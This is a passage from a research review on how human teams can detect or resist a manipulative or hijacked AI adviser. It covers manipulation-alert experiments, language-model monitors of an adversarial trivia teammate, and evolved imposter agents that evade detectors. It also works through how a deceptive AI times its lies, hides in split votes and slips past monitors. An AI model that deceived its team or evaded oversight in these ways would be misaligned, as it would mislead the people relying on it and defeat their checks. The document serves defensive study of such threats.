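| Live alert that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across the five groups, 120 of the 150 participants flagged no manipulative replies, including some who had just read definitions of all five tactics. The briefings seem to have raised flagging somewhat, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. When participants rated at the end how much manipulation they had encountered, their ratings did not differ significantly between groups either.

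It is less clear whether the briefings changed people's choices. Each briefed group followed the AI about 12 percentage points less often than the group without help, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073 for both). The two briefed groups got nearly the same briefing and had nearly the same result. If they are pooled, the gap calculated from the published averages and spreads is almost three standard errors, which chance alone would seldom produce. The researchers did not plan that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered one, but it suggests that the briefing had some effect that groups of 30 were too small to confirm. Writing an example of a manipulative message had no visible additional effect.

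People may also fail to resist a tactic they recognise. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one person in four noticed that an assistant was promoting sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the assistant's influence. In another experiment they cite, people who correctly recognised the steering still often chose the promoted product. In their own data, which cover different tactics, people flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience most often, at 14 per cent, yet followed the suggestion that came next in 73 per cent of cases. They may have thought the suggestion was good even if the claim seemed odd.

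### Alerts during the conversation

The live alerts came from AI Watchdog, a separate program that appeared beside the chat as an animated dog. A second language model checked each exchange for the five tactics. When it found one, the dog barked and the alert showed the suspected tactic and a question about the reply, without recommending a decision. In one condition, people could dismiss the alert and carry on, while in the other the chat stayed locked until they typed an answer.

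The dismissible alert lowered the share of steered choices in which people followed the AI from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. It was the only aid that still differed significantly from no help after statistical correction (p = 0.004). The effect was large for the hotel choice, where half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got this alert.

This alert changed people's behaviour without measurably changing how much manipulation they recognised. The low flagging rate may be misleading, because people have little reason to flag a message that the barking-dog alert has just flagged for them. That objection applies less to their final ratings of how much manipulation they had encountered, which did not rise either. People may have treated the alert as a cue to look at the alternatives, and then chosen the better hotel without concluding that the chatbot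 had tried to manipulate them.

The researchers had predicted that the required written reply would work best. In research on single decisions, making people stop and think has often reduced overreliance on AI. Here, the people who had to write followed the AI in 63.0 per cent of the steered choices, which did not differ significantly from the group without help. Nor did it differ significantly from the group that could dismiss the alert, so the experiment does not show that the writing did harm. The researchers suggest that composing a reply takes attention that people need to examine the message, but they did not measure attention.

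The experiment also does not show that live alerts work better than a briefing. The dismissible alert had a statistically significant effect and the briefings narrowly missed significance, but only about six percentage points separated them. A team could use both, though the combination is untested. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest it as a next step.

The figures for following the AI do not measure how often people were harmed. In eight of the ten cases, people accepted or declined a suggestion that came with some manipulation, and many would have accepted the same suggestion from an honest assistant. The experiment had no group with an honest chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the 71.7 per cent was due to manipulation. Participants also did not have to pay for the hotel.

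The alerts were also less accurate than the first tests suggested. The detector agreed with the script on 92 per cent of 90 replies when the researchers chose it from nine candidates, but on only about 80 per cent during the experiment. In the group with dismissible alerts, the average participant got an alert on 8.7 of the ten scripted manipulations (a sensitivity of 87 per cent) and on 4.1 of the 18 other replies (a false positive rate of 23 per cent). About one alert in three therefore fell on a reply that was meant to be harmless.

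The script is an imperfect guide to which replies were manipulative, because the chatbot wrote new replies each time. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 replies without seeing the script. Each found manipulation in 88 per cent of the replies that were supposed to contain it and in 2 per cent of the rest. So unplanned manipulation could explain only a small part of the extra alerts.

The detector's task was easier in this test than it would be in a working team, for two reasons. First, more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If only one in a hundred were, the same error rates would make about 96 per cent of the alerts false. Second, the detector's instructions closely matched the chatbot's. For the hotel, the chatbot had to describe the less favoured option in exactly one sentence, and the detector had to look for one option with several sentences and another with only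 one. Whoever builds a monitor for the pump team will not have the instructions a vendor used to hijack its adviser.

### Alerts that reveal the hidden aim

Smith and colleagues tested fuller alerts, from a system called DISARM, in their experiment with an adviser that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Of the 488 participants, 250 talked to the adviser without help and 238 did so with DISARM. Again, each conversation had one person and one AI. Participants chose one of several everyday topics on which they had no firm views, such as how to manage their money, and sent the adviser seven to ten messages.

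DISARM showed nothing during the adviser's first three replies, then interrupted the chat with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. After that, a small label under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. One click highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and revealed its hidden aim. A summary showed a running count for the whole conversation. The researchers had dropped a more detailed panel after people in 12 trial interviews found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

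Those interviews also suggest that people can notice crude manipulation on their own. The first version of the adviser was so blunt that participants often saw through it and lost interest in the alerts. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment, and an adversary could do the same after testing an adviser on a few volunteers.

The adviser tried to convince participants of a statement, and they rated how true they thought it was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the adviser's position without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. The difference is about half a standard deviation, and after adjusting for topic, the true effect is probably between 8 and 16 points. Participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about the same amount in both groups.

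DISARM also made people more suspicious of the adviser. On a seven-point scale, people with alerts rated their trust in the adviser's good intentions at 3.51, compared with 5.02 for those without, and they saw its advice as more biased. Trust in its intentions fell by more than four-fifths of a standard deviation, while intention to act on its advice fell by about half a standard deviation. Some people apparently concluded that the adviser had bad intentions but still thought its advice might be worth following.

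The conversations show the same gap. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from the people who had DISARM. In 40.5 per cent, the person went along with the conversation, and in 28.4 per cent they argued with the substance of the adviser's claims. Only 4.6 per cent challenged the adviser's motives. The 1,927 messages include those sent before the first alert, and even after it people generally had to open an explanation or the summary to see the hidden aim. People who went along more often also moved further toward the adviser's position, but this correlation may arise because people who are hard to persuade argue more.

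The alerts in the two experiments may have had different effects on recognition because they contained different information. AI Watchdog's alerts named a suspected tactic and asked people to reconsider, while DISARM's revealed that the adviser had a hidden aim and what it was. A pump team, for example, would learn from the first kind of alert that a paragraph is one-sided, and from the second that the adviser is trying to sell Supplier B. The measures also differed, as AI Watchdog's participants rated how much manipulation they had seen, while DISARM's rated the adviser and its advice.

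The 12-point reduction may overstate the protection. Someone who has just learned that a chatbot is manipulating them may report an unchanged opinion because that seems like the right answer. The experiment measured beliefs within one session, not what people did later. It also had no group with an honest adviser, so it cannot show whether a mistaken alert would lead people to reject good advice.

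Neither experiment shows what happens when several people see the same alert. One member who takes it seriously could persuade the others, just as a single report to intelligence was enough to stop the drone. Or each member could assume that someone else will deal with it. Which of these happens affects how a team should use alerts, and an experiment could test it by giving the alert to one member in some teams and to every member in others.

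The largest obstacle to using DISARM in practice is that its alerts relied on the adviser's own plan. The adviser had to choose a tactic and a hidden aim before it wrote each reply, and DISARM displayed that choice. Smith and colleagues designed it this way to test the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector. A hospital could not read the plan of an adviser that a vendor had hijacked, so it would have to identify subtle tactics like these from the replies alone. Smith and colleagues had tried this with little success. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels matched theirs scarcely better than chance, with scores between 0.01 and 0.11.

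## Can a monitor detect it from patterns of influence?

Smith and colleagues could not get a language model to recognise manipulative tactics reliably from the wording of a chat. A monitor can instead track who follows the AI's advice, when they follow it, and how the decision turns out. This is worth trying because the trivia AI only displayed answers and never wrote a chat message.

### What a monitor can record

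The records of the trivia game contain every member's answer, the influence points, the players' chat and the difficulty of each question. Software could also log when people send messages. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), which studied teams made up only of AIs, also measured how often members check each teammate's claims. Checking takes effort, so when a member stops checking, that is stronger evidence of trust than saying they trust a teammate. For the pump team, software could log how often the pharmacist opens a bid after reading the adviser's summary of it.

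The trivia adversary left several traces in these records. It attacked in 260 of its 375 rounds (69 per cent), whereas the honest AI had been wrong 25 per cent of the time. Its lies matched the answer of a player with a good record. Under the more effective attack, the players put fewer and fewer points on its answers.

A monitor can detect the rise in errors only if it has the right answers. It can detect the fall in influence without them, but only after the players have begun to lose trust on their own. The level of influence is also ambiguous, because a good adviser gains a large influence weight and an honest adviser loses it after a stretch of poor advice.

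The human teammates' decisions can also mislead a monitor. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested people on a drone surveillance task in virtual reality and combined their recorded decisions into simulated teams. Under a high workload, a majority vote of eight people was right 99.0 per cent of the time when the AI's cue was correct and 42.6 per cent when it was wrong. When the cue was wrong, people's confidence barely tracked their accuracy (a correlation of 0.158), so giving confident people more weight raised the team's accuracy only to 54.4 per cent. Misled people agree with each other, so a monitor that treats agreement as a healthy sign would miss the problem.

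Baker and colleagues reached 68.3 per cent by relying on brain signals recorded before each person responded. This method protects the decision but doesn't identify the adversary. It also requires electrodes, which few hospitals will fit to their purchasing staff.

### Language models as monitors

*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, from March 2026, is the most direct test of a monitor in a human-AI team. Musaffar and colleagues gave the records of the 25 trivia games to four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to classify the AI's behaviour as malicious or not. The models worked on stored records, so no team received an alarm.

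The researchers took samples of ten rounds, five rounds and one round from the games. Each team's first ten rounds formed an honest sample, and a random run of ten from rounds 11 to 25 formed an adversarial one, which made 50 ten-round samples. The researchers also built 100 five-round samples, half honest and half adversarial, and used each of the 625 rounds as a one-round sample. Shorter samples matter because a monitor that needs ten rounds of misbehaviour allows a lot of harm before it detects the adversary.

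| Rounds per sample | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | o3 | 82.0% accuracy |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% accuracy |
| 10 | GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% accuracy |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 51.2% accuracy |
| 5 | o3 | 82.4% accuracy |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% accuracy |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% accuracy |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 82.6% accuracy |
| 1 | All models without fine-tuning | 0% sensitivity, 0% false positive rate |
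| 1 | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 100% sensitivity, 17.8% false positive rate |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on the samples of ten and five rounds, so GPT-4o did no better than chance on ten rounds. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) with 50 examples took the smallest model from useless to competitive on five rounds.

Without fine-tuning, every model classified every round as benign. Musaffar and colleagues describe this as a benign bias and link it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to be too agreeable. A less worrying explanation is that "benign" is the sensible verdict when adversaries are rare. If one AI teammate in a hundred is adversarial and errs as often as the one in this study, a single wrong answer raises the probability that the AI is adversarial from 1 per cent to just under 3 per cent. The prompt also stated that a normal AI is sometimes wrong.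 Fine-tuning on a set in which half the rounds were attacks trained the model for far more adversaries than a working team is likely to meet.

A monitor that wrongly flags 17.8 per cent of benign rounds will soon flag any honest AI, because false alarms accumulate over a long game. The researchers therefore tried raising an alarm only after several flags, and accuracy peaked at about 78 per cent at a threshold of three flags. They consider this comparable to the results on longer samples. But the paper does not specify whether the 78 per cent is a share of games, phases or rounds, so the comparison is hard to check.

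### What 25 games can show

The published margins of error are too narrow. For GPT-4.1 on ten rounds, the 95 per cent interval runs from 79.8 to 82.6 per cent, a range of less than two samples out of 50. An interval that narrow can reflect how much a model's verdicts vary when it judges the same samples repeatedly, but not how much the result would change with different teams. If 41 of 50 samples were classified correctly, an ordinary calculation gives a range of roughly 69 to 90 per cent, and even that treats two samples from the same team as unrelated. The better models beat chance, but o3's lead over GPT-4.1 amounts to less than half a sample.

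The fine-tuned result on five rounds is also weaker evidence because the researchers picked the 50 training samples at random and tested on the other 50. The same team could appear in both sets, so a model could score higher because it had already trained on data from those players. For single rounds, the researchers avoided this by training on three teams and testing on the other 22.

A more basic problem is that all the honest samples come from the first ten rounds and all the adversarial ones from the last fifteen, so anything that changes as a game goes on could help a monitor tell them apart. Players get to know each other, stop discussing the rules and perhaps grow bored. They also complain about the AI once it has let them down, and a monitor that reads those complaints is only picking up what the players themselves discovered late. The prompt warned that people may be quick to distrust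 a helpful AI, but that doesn't remove the pattern from the data.

Teams with an honest AI for all 25 rounds would show whether the fine-tuned model was responding partly to the stage of the game, but the experiment had none. The existing records allow a partial check. The AI behaved benignly 115 times in the last fifteen rounds, so the researchers could compare how often the model wrongly flagged those rounds and the early ones. A higher rate in the late rounds would mean that the model was responding partly to the stage of the game.

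The random choice of late rounds also hides the fact that the adversary lied more aggressively toward the end, when it had less trust left to protect. A monitor may recognise those rounds most easily, but most of the harm is done by then.

### The correct answer in the prompt

The paper is inconsistent about whether the monitors were given the correct answers. One passage lists the correct answer among the data in each sample, but in another the researchers say they deliberately withheld it from the monitor. The prompt in the appendix includes a "Correct Option" for the round.

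If the monitors had the correct answers, a simple rule could account for the best result in the table: flag every round in which the AI is wrong. Assuming that every attack involves a wrong answer, this rule catches all 260 attacks. Its only false alarms are the honest AI's ordinary mistakes, which occur in a quarter of 250 rounds, or about 62 of the 365 benign rounds. The rule's sensitivity is therefore 100 per cent and its false positive rate 17 per cent, almost exactly what the fine-tuned model achieved. The match does not prove that the model learned this rule, but the result can be explained without a subtler one.

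Counting errors would also have beaten the language models on ten rounds. If the honest AI errs 25 per cent of the time and the adversary 69 per cent, independently in each round, a rule that raises an alarm at five or more errors in ten rounds is right about 93 per cent of the time. The best language model was right 82 per cent of the time. Musaffar and colleagues write in their abstract that simple heuristics do not easily identify the adversary, but they report no test of such a heuristic.

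If the answers were hidden, about 80 per cent accuracy from behaviour alone would be a much more interesting result. Rerunning the experiment without that line of the prompt would show whether the accuracy depended on seeing the answers.

The monitors were given some information about the task, so the claim that they needed none is also too strong. They never saw the questions, but the prompt described a trivia game, defined a malicious AI as one that gives wrong answers on purpose, and explained that even a normal AI does worse on hard questions. In some versions it also described how the adversary chose its lies. Nobody could write such a prompt for the pump team without already suspecting what the adviser was doing.

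### How quickly could a simple count work?

The following illustrative calculation uses the game's error rates but does not come from the paper. It applies the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, which is updated after each result and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

The test compares two hypotheses: that the AI is honest and errs 25 per cent of the time, or that it is adversarial and errs 69 per cent of the time. It keeps a score that starts at zero. Each result changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is from the adversary than from the honest AI:

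after an error: ln(0.69 ÷ 0.25) ≈ +1.02

after a correct answer: ln(0.31 ÷ 0.75) ≈ −0.88

The test flags the AI when the score reaches ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.94, and clears it at −2.94, which keeps both kinds of mistake near 5 per cent. Three errors in a row are enough to flag it, and four correct answers in a row to clear it. Against the adversary, the score rises by an average of 0.69 × 1.02 − 0.31 × 0.88 ≈ 0.43 per round. Allowing for the 5 per cent of cases that end at the wrong limit, the test takes about 0.9 × 2.94 ÷ 0.43, or six rounds.

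An adversary that lies less often is much harder to catch, even if the team knows its error rate and sets up the test to match:

| Adversary's error rate | Average decisions before a verdict | Errors in that time beyond an honest AI's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 69% | about 6 | about 3 |
| 50% | about 18 | about 5 |
| 35% | about 107 | about 11 |

The patient adversary does more damage before the test catches it, because lying less often delays detection by a larger factor than it reduces the rate of lying. It can also choose which decisions to corrupt, while the test counts every error the same. Some decisions, such as a hospital's purchase of infusion pumps, are not repeated 107 times.

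The test can also end too early. If it began in the first round of the trivia game, it would on average clear the AI after about six rounds, before the attack had started. The monitor could instead keep testing and reset the score to zero whenever it fell below zero, so that a long good record wouldn't offset later signs of an attack. But a test that never ends will eventually flag an honest AI too.

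All of this requires someone to know the right answers and how often an honest AI errs. If the questions become harder and an honest AI starts to err 35 per cent of the time, the score rises as it would for a patient adversary. The test detects a change in accuracy, so it cannot distinguish a faulty adviser from a hostile one.

### Do the influence weights help?

Musaffar and colleagues repeated the ten-round test, leaving out the influence points and the difficulty of the questions. o3 did worse, but the other three models improved, and GPT-4o did better than chance for the first time.

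If the influence weights carried much of the signal, removing them should have made the models worse at detection, but most of them did better. The researchers suggest that o3, the only one of the four models built to reason at length before answering, may have overfitted to secondary features, while the simpler models relied on broader cues in behaviour. Because the researchers removed both items together, we can't tell which one had been hurting performance. With 50 samples, some of the changes may also be noise. Still, this is the only test of what influence data add to a monitor of a human-AI team.

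The players' chat looks more promising. In the original trivia paper, Musaffar and colleagues had language models assign the influence points, based on who had been right in earlier rounds and what everyone had answered in the current one. GPT-4o-mini scored notably higher when it could also read the chat, while a longer history of right and wrong answers made little difference. Perhaps the chat helped by showing when a player was clearly hesitant.

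Those models still lost points to the attack, though the prompt warned them that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams over the whole game, but it was also among the models that lost most when the AI turned adversarial, partly because it had been doing so well before. Picking the best answer each round is a different task from identifying an adversary, but a monitor that assigned influence as these models did would have been misled along with the players.

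If this result holds, it is convenient for an ordinary team, because the pharmacist, nurse and finance officer produce a chat log but no influence points.

### Newer models, and adversaries that adapt

The detection study used models well behind the current ones, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer models on a human-AI team. The closest evidence comes from games and from teams of AIs.

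*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified version of Avalon, a game in which two of five players secretly work against the rest. A detector plays one of the three loyal members and must identify the two traitors from the discussion, the votes and the outcome of each mission. Its F1 score combines the share of traitors caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Over 100 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.797 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.716. After only the first round of a game, they scored 0.707 and 0.615.

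These scores are less impressive than they sound. Two of the four players under suspicion are always traitors, so a detector that accused all four would catch every traitor, be right in half of its accusations and score 0.67. GPT-5.6 Sol scores only slightly higher. A real team might have no traitor, and the monitor would not be told either way. Language models also wrote most of the dialogue, following a list of 37 tactics. Saad and colleagues trained a much smaller model on such games, and it matched Claude Opus 5.5 on new ones. Training also helped on 20 games with human players.

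The trivia adversary planned around the players' trust and had no monitor to evade. Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who optimised against the monitor might exploit its tendency to infer good intentions. Evidence on such adversaries comes from all-AI teams. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), four AI agents discussed and voted on chess moves, with one of them arguing for a weak move. An automated search refined the imposter's approach over many generations, favouring strategies that did more damage and escaped detectors trained on earlier generations.

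The search produced 240 strategies, and the later ones were much more harmful. Without an imposter, the team's median game ended with the team about two pawns ahead. With early strategies, the median was about one pawn behind, and with the most evolved ones it was nearly three pawns behind.

A monitor built from the same model as the agents, and given no examples, missed 61 per cent of the imposters. With a few labelled examples in its prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 99.6 per cent but wrongly flagged 6 to 11 per cent of the honest agents. In the trivia experiment, monitors similarly missed adversaries when they had no examples, and when given examples they caught them but also wrongly flagged some honest members. Le Mercier and colleagues also trained a small detector that can adjust to a new strategy from 20 labelled examples. Someone has to catch and label those 20 cases first, so a hospital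 that has never detected a hijacked adviser would have no examples of its own to use.

Methods that model who influences whom have a mixed record in AI teams. *MAADBench* (2026) scores detectors of abnormal behaviour by how often they rate a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. Among methods trained only on normal behaviour, the best of those that use a graph of the agents' interactions scored 0.70, and another scored 0.42. Language models given no examples scored between 0.54 and 0.60.

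Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Go Rogue* that graph-based monitors do poorly against stealthy attacks. Their method, which reads the models' internal activity, scored 0.22 higher on F1 in one setting. But it needs access to the suspect model's internals, which someone who buys an AI adviser from a vendor rarely has.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) applies a graph of influence to people, but its results are too unreliable to use here. The study showed 120 people manipulative and neutral AI replies, then let them read excerpts from earlier participants' decisions. These excerpts form the links in the graph. The participants never worked as a team, and the reported 86.4 per cent accuracy is for predicting how people behaved, not for detecting a manipulator.

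The statistics are also inconsistent. The main test result implies that manipulation explained about 19 per cent of the relevant variation, but the paper reports 41 per cent. It also gives the correlation between the strength of manipulation and people's vulnerability as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. The study by Asif and colleagues provides no basis for a monitor, although they may well be right that manipulation spreads from person to person.

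### The rhythm of messages

A monitor could also look only at when people write messages, not at what they write. The Arizona State researchers did this with the drone teams, using joint recurrence analysis. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* describes this across three experiments. The method works without the right answers or the content of the messages, so it would suit teams whose conversations are confidential.

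The method divides a 40-minute mission into minutes and records for each member whether they sent a message (1) or not (0) in that minute. It then compares every minute with every other and marks the pairs in which all three members repeat what they did before. On a grid with time along both axes, a repeated sequence of minutes appears as a diagonal line of marks. The main measure, determinism, is the share of marks that lie on such lines:

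determinism = Σ l × P(l), for lines of at least the minimum length ÷ Σ l × P(l), for all lines

Here l is the length of a line and P(l) is how often lines of that length occur. If the navigator and pilot write in every odd minute and the photographer writes in every even minute, the pattern repeats perfectly and determinism is 100 per cent.

A hijacked member could plausibly disturb this rhythm, since the researchers' main finding is that one member, the pilot, can gradually change how the others communicate. In the second experiment, determinism was 52 per cent in teams with a software pilot, 47 per cent in teams whose pilot was an experimenter trained to coordinate well, and 34 per cent in teams with an untrained human pilot. The teams with an experimenter as pilot performed best, so a very rigid or very loose rhythm may be a sign of trouble.

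But many harmless things also change the rhythm. In the first experiment every pilot was human, and the conditions differed only in whether the other two members believed the pilot was a machine. In the examples given, determinism was 46 per cent when the others knew the pilot was human and 77.6 per cent when they thought it was synthetic. Silence also raises determinism, because minutes in which nobody writes all look alike. The high determinism in the software pilot's team came partly from stretches when all three members were quiet.

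The third experiment included the hijacked pilot, but the researchers did not use determinism to detect the attack and report no sensitivity or false positive rate. They calculated determinism over a whole mission, so the ten minutes of the attack were mixed with thirty minutes of ordinary flying. The measure also depends largely on how the humans react. In the team that most needs an alarm, the navigator accepts the pilot's denial and keeps writing as usual, which leaves the rhythm unchanged.

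The researchers could run a first test on the stored messages by calculating determinism for the minutes just before and during the attack in every team, and for the same minutes of the earlier missions. This would show how often an alarm would have sounded in each. Ten one-minute steps may be too few for a stable figure, in which case the method is too slow for an attack of this kind.

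## Does comparing its advice with independent answers expose it?

In the answer-first procedure, people record their own answers before they see the AI's. This may keep them from anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer they see, and it leaves a record to compare with the AI's advice. In the pump case, the pharmacist, the nurse and the finance officer would each write down their choice of supplier and their reasons before opening the adviser's recommendation.

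The trivia teams followed this procedure in every round, and the attack still worked. Musaffar and colleagues gave the players' answers to the program that planned the attack, so the adversary could choose to lie in rounds where the humans disagreed and a lie could change the team's answer.

### How an adversary hides in the record

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the experiment. Three people answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An honest AI is right 75 per cent of the time, also independently. An adversarial AI sees the humans' answers first. It joins them when all three agree and gives the wrong answer in every split round, meaning a round in which the humans disagree before the AI speaks. (The trivia adversary was subtler, because it could also tell the truth in a split round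 to protect its reputation.)

All three people are right in 21.6 per cent of rounds (0.6³) and all three are wrong in 6.4 per cent (0.4³). The other 72 per cent are split. The majority is right in 64.8 per cent of all rounds, and in 60 per cent of the split ones. The two AIs therefore disagree with the majority at these rates:

honest AI: 0.648 × 0.25 + 0.352 × 0.75 ≈ 0.426

adversary: 0.72 × 0.60 = 0.432

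| | Honest AI | Adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the right answer | 75% | 21.6% |
| Disagrees with the majority, all rounds | 42.6% | 43.2% |
| Disagrees with the majority, split rounds only | 45% | 60% |
| Contradicts a unanimous team, when there is one | 36% | 0% |

If a team only counted how often the AI disagreed with it, an honest AI that is right three times in four would look almost the same as an adversary that is wrong nearly four times in five. The difference appears when the team looks at unanimous and split rounds separately. When the team is unanimous, the honest AI contradicts it in about 36 per cent of rounds and the adversary never does.

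This sign takes many rounds to detect. Only 28 per cent of rounds are unanimous, so an honest AI has about a 7 per cent chance of never contradicting a unanimous team in 25 rounds. An AI that isn't adversarial may also show this sign because it is too agreeable, or because the team agreed on easy questions and a good AI had no reason to object. An adversary that knows about the test can pass it by occasionally contradicting the team when all three people are correct. It loses some trust by doing this but gives the team no help.

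A better defence would be to hide the humans' answers from the AI until it has committed to its own. Suppose the adversary in the example lies just as often, but at random because it can't see which rounds are split. It then disagrees with the majority in 58 per cent of all rounds and contradicts the humans in 65 per cent of the rounds where they all agree, both well above the honest AI's rates. The adversary might still guess which questions will divide people. The pump team's adviser reads the group's chat, so the three people would have to write their answers somewhere else. The trivia experiment did not test this change, which would be easy to make.

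### Does answering first protect the decision?

The idea of making people think before they rely on an AI comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

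When the AI was wrong, people using these three slower designs chose its wrong ingredient 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once. They found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the other group. But people with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time, so the slower designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the slower designs made no difference to accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs for these figures and found no significant differences among them, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

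People rated the slower designs as more complex. Across the experiment, those who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which design protects a team. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Answering first also requires people to do the whole task themselves, so a hospital that bought an adviser to spare its staff from reading the bids would lose most of that benefit.

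Buçinca and colleagues studied an AI that made ordinary mistakes, while *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested advice that was misleading on purpose. In Yan's study, 240 student teachers at a Chinese university read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Each participant received 12 recommendations, six of them misleading. Seven experts had checked that the misleading advice was wrong but sounded plausible. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in front of the class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on pupils at random.

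| | Answered first | Saw the advice first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading advice: right plan and right reason | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied it completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Good advice: right plan and right reason | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. The third was not, but its margin of error includes a loss of around ten percentage points. When the advice was misleading, the people who answered first did about as well as a third group that worked without AI, while the people who saw the advice first did worse. Even so, in 10.3 per cent of the misleading cases, someone who had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer after reading the advice.

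This is the best evidence that answering first protects people from hostile advice, but it comes from one study, which Yan did not preregister. Each participant worked alone, and the recommendations were fixed texts, so no adversary could adapt them to people's answers.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with a less encouraging result. In it, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal defendants from witness testimony. A supposed AI assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third wrongly, a small version of building trust and then betraying it. In the third case, 66.2 per cent of the people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had. But after the first group saw the wrong assessment, only 43.2 per cent of their final verdicts were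 correct. This was not significantly different from the 34.2 per cent of correct verdicts that people who saw the assessment first gave when they responded to it.

Few people adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright. Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and the published counts imply that 32 of the 74 people who had answered first ended up choosing "medium". That much doubt may be enough for an adversary that wants to block a decision rather than reverse it.

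It isn't clear why the protection lasted in Yan's experiment but mostly disappeared in the Spanish one. Yan's participants had to commit to a reason as well as a choice, which may have helped them test the advice. Or the middle option in the Spanish experiment may have made it easy to avoid taking a side. If committing to a reason helps, the pump team should write down why each person prefers a supplier, which takes only a few more minutes.

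### Better judgement, or just less agreement?

A procedure can reduce overreliance in two ways. People may get better at telling good advice from bad, or they may simply follow the AI less often, in which case they also lose good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of good advice followed) − z(share of bad advice followed)

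Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means people follow bad advice as readily as good advice.

Yan did not report this measure, but it can be roughly estimated from the shares of complete agreement with the AI as 0.5 for people who saw the advice first and 1.0 for people who answered first. On these figures, answering first made people better at judging the advice. Both values are too high, because people who would have chosen the right answer anyway are counted as having followed good advice. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, by contrast, overreliance fell but overall accuracy stayed the same, so rejecting more good advice seems to have offset the benefit of rejecting more bad advice.

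Changing only how the AI presents its advice seems to help less. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied the detail of the advice and the explanations that came with it, using an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. People's responses changed almost exactly as they would if they had agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

### How far people move from their first answer

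A recorded first answer lets a team measure how much the AI influenced it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their own answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is for numerical answers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If the nurse expects eight failed alarms a year, the adviser predicts two and she settles on five, the weight is 0.5 because she moved halfway from her estimate to the adviser's. The trivia players reported a version of this weight in points, but an ordinary team could calculate it without asking its members whom they trust.

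People move a long way toward an AI's advice even after committing to their own answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own estimates moved about halfway to the AI's, giving it an average weight of 0.51. They moved whether the advice made their estimates better or worse, and seemed to move further under time pressure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found weights of 0.55 and 0.65 for two AI sources in a forecasting task. Advice from a human expert also got a weight of 0.55, so a weight of this size is no reason to suspect an AI.

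Less confident people are much more likely to adopt an AI's answer over their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer to a visual puzzle differed from the AI's. The least confident people adopted the AI's answer in 81.8 per cent of cases and the most confident in 35.9 per cent. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, though the direction is unsurprising. An adversary with access to people's confidence ratings can tell where a lie is likely to work, so a team that records confidence should keep it from the AI too.

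### Deciding without seeing the advice

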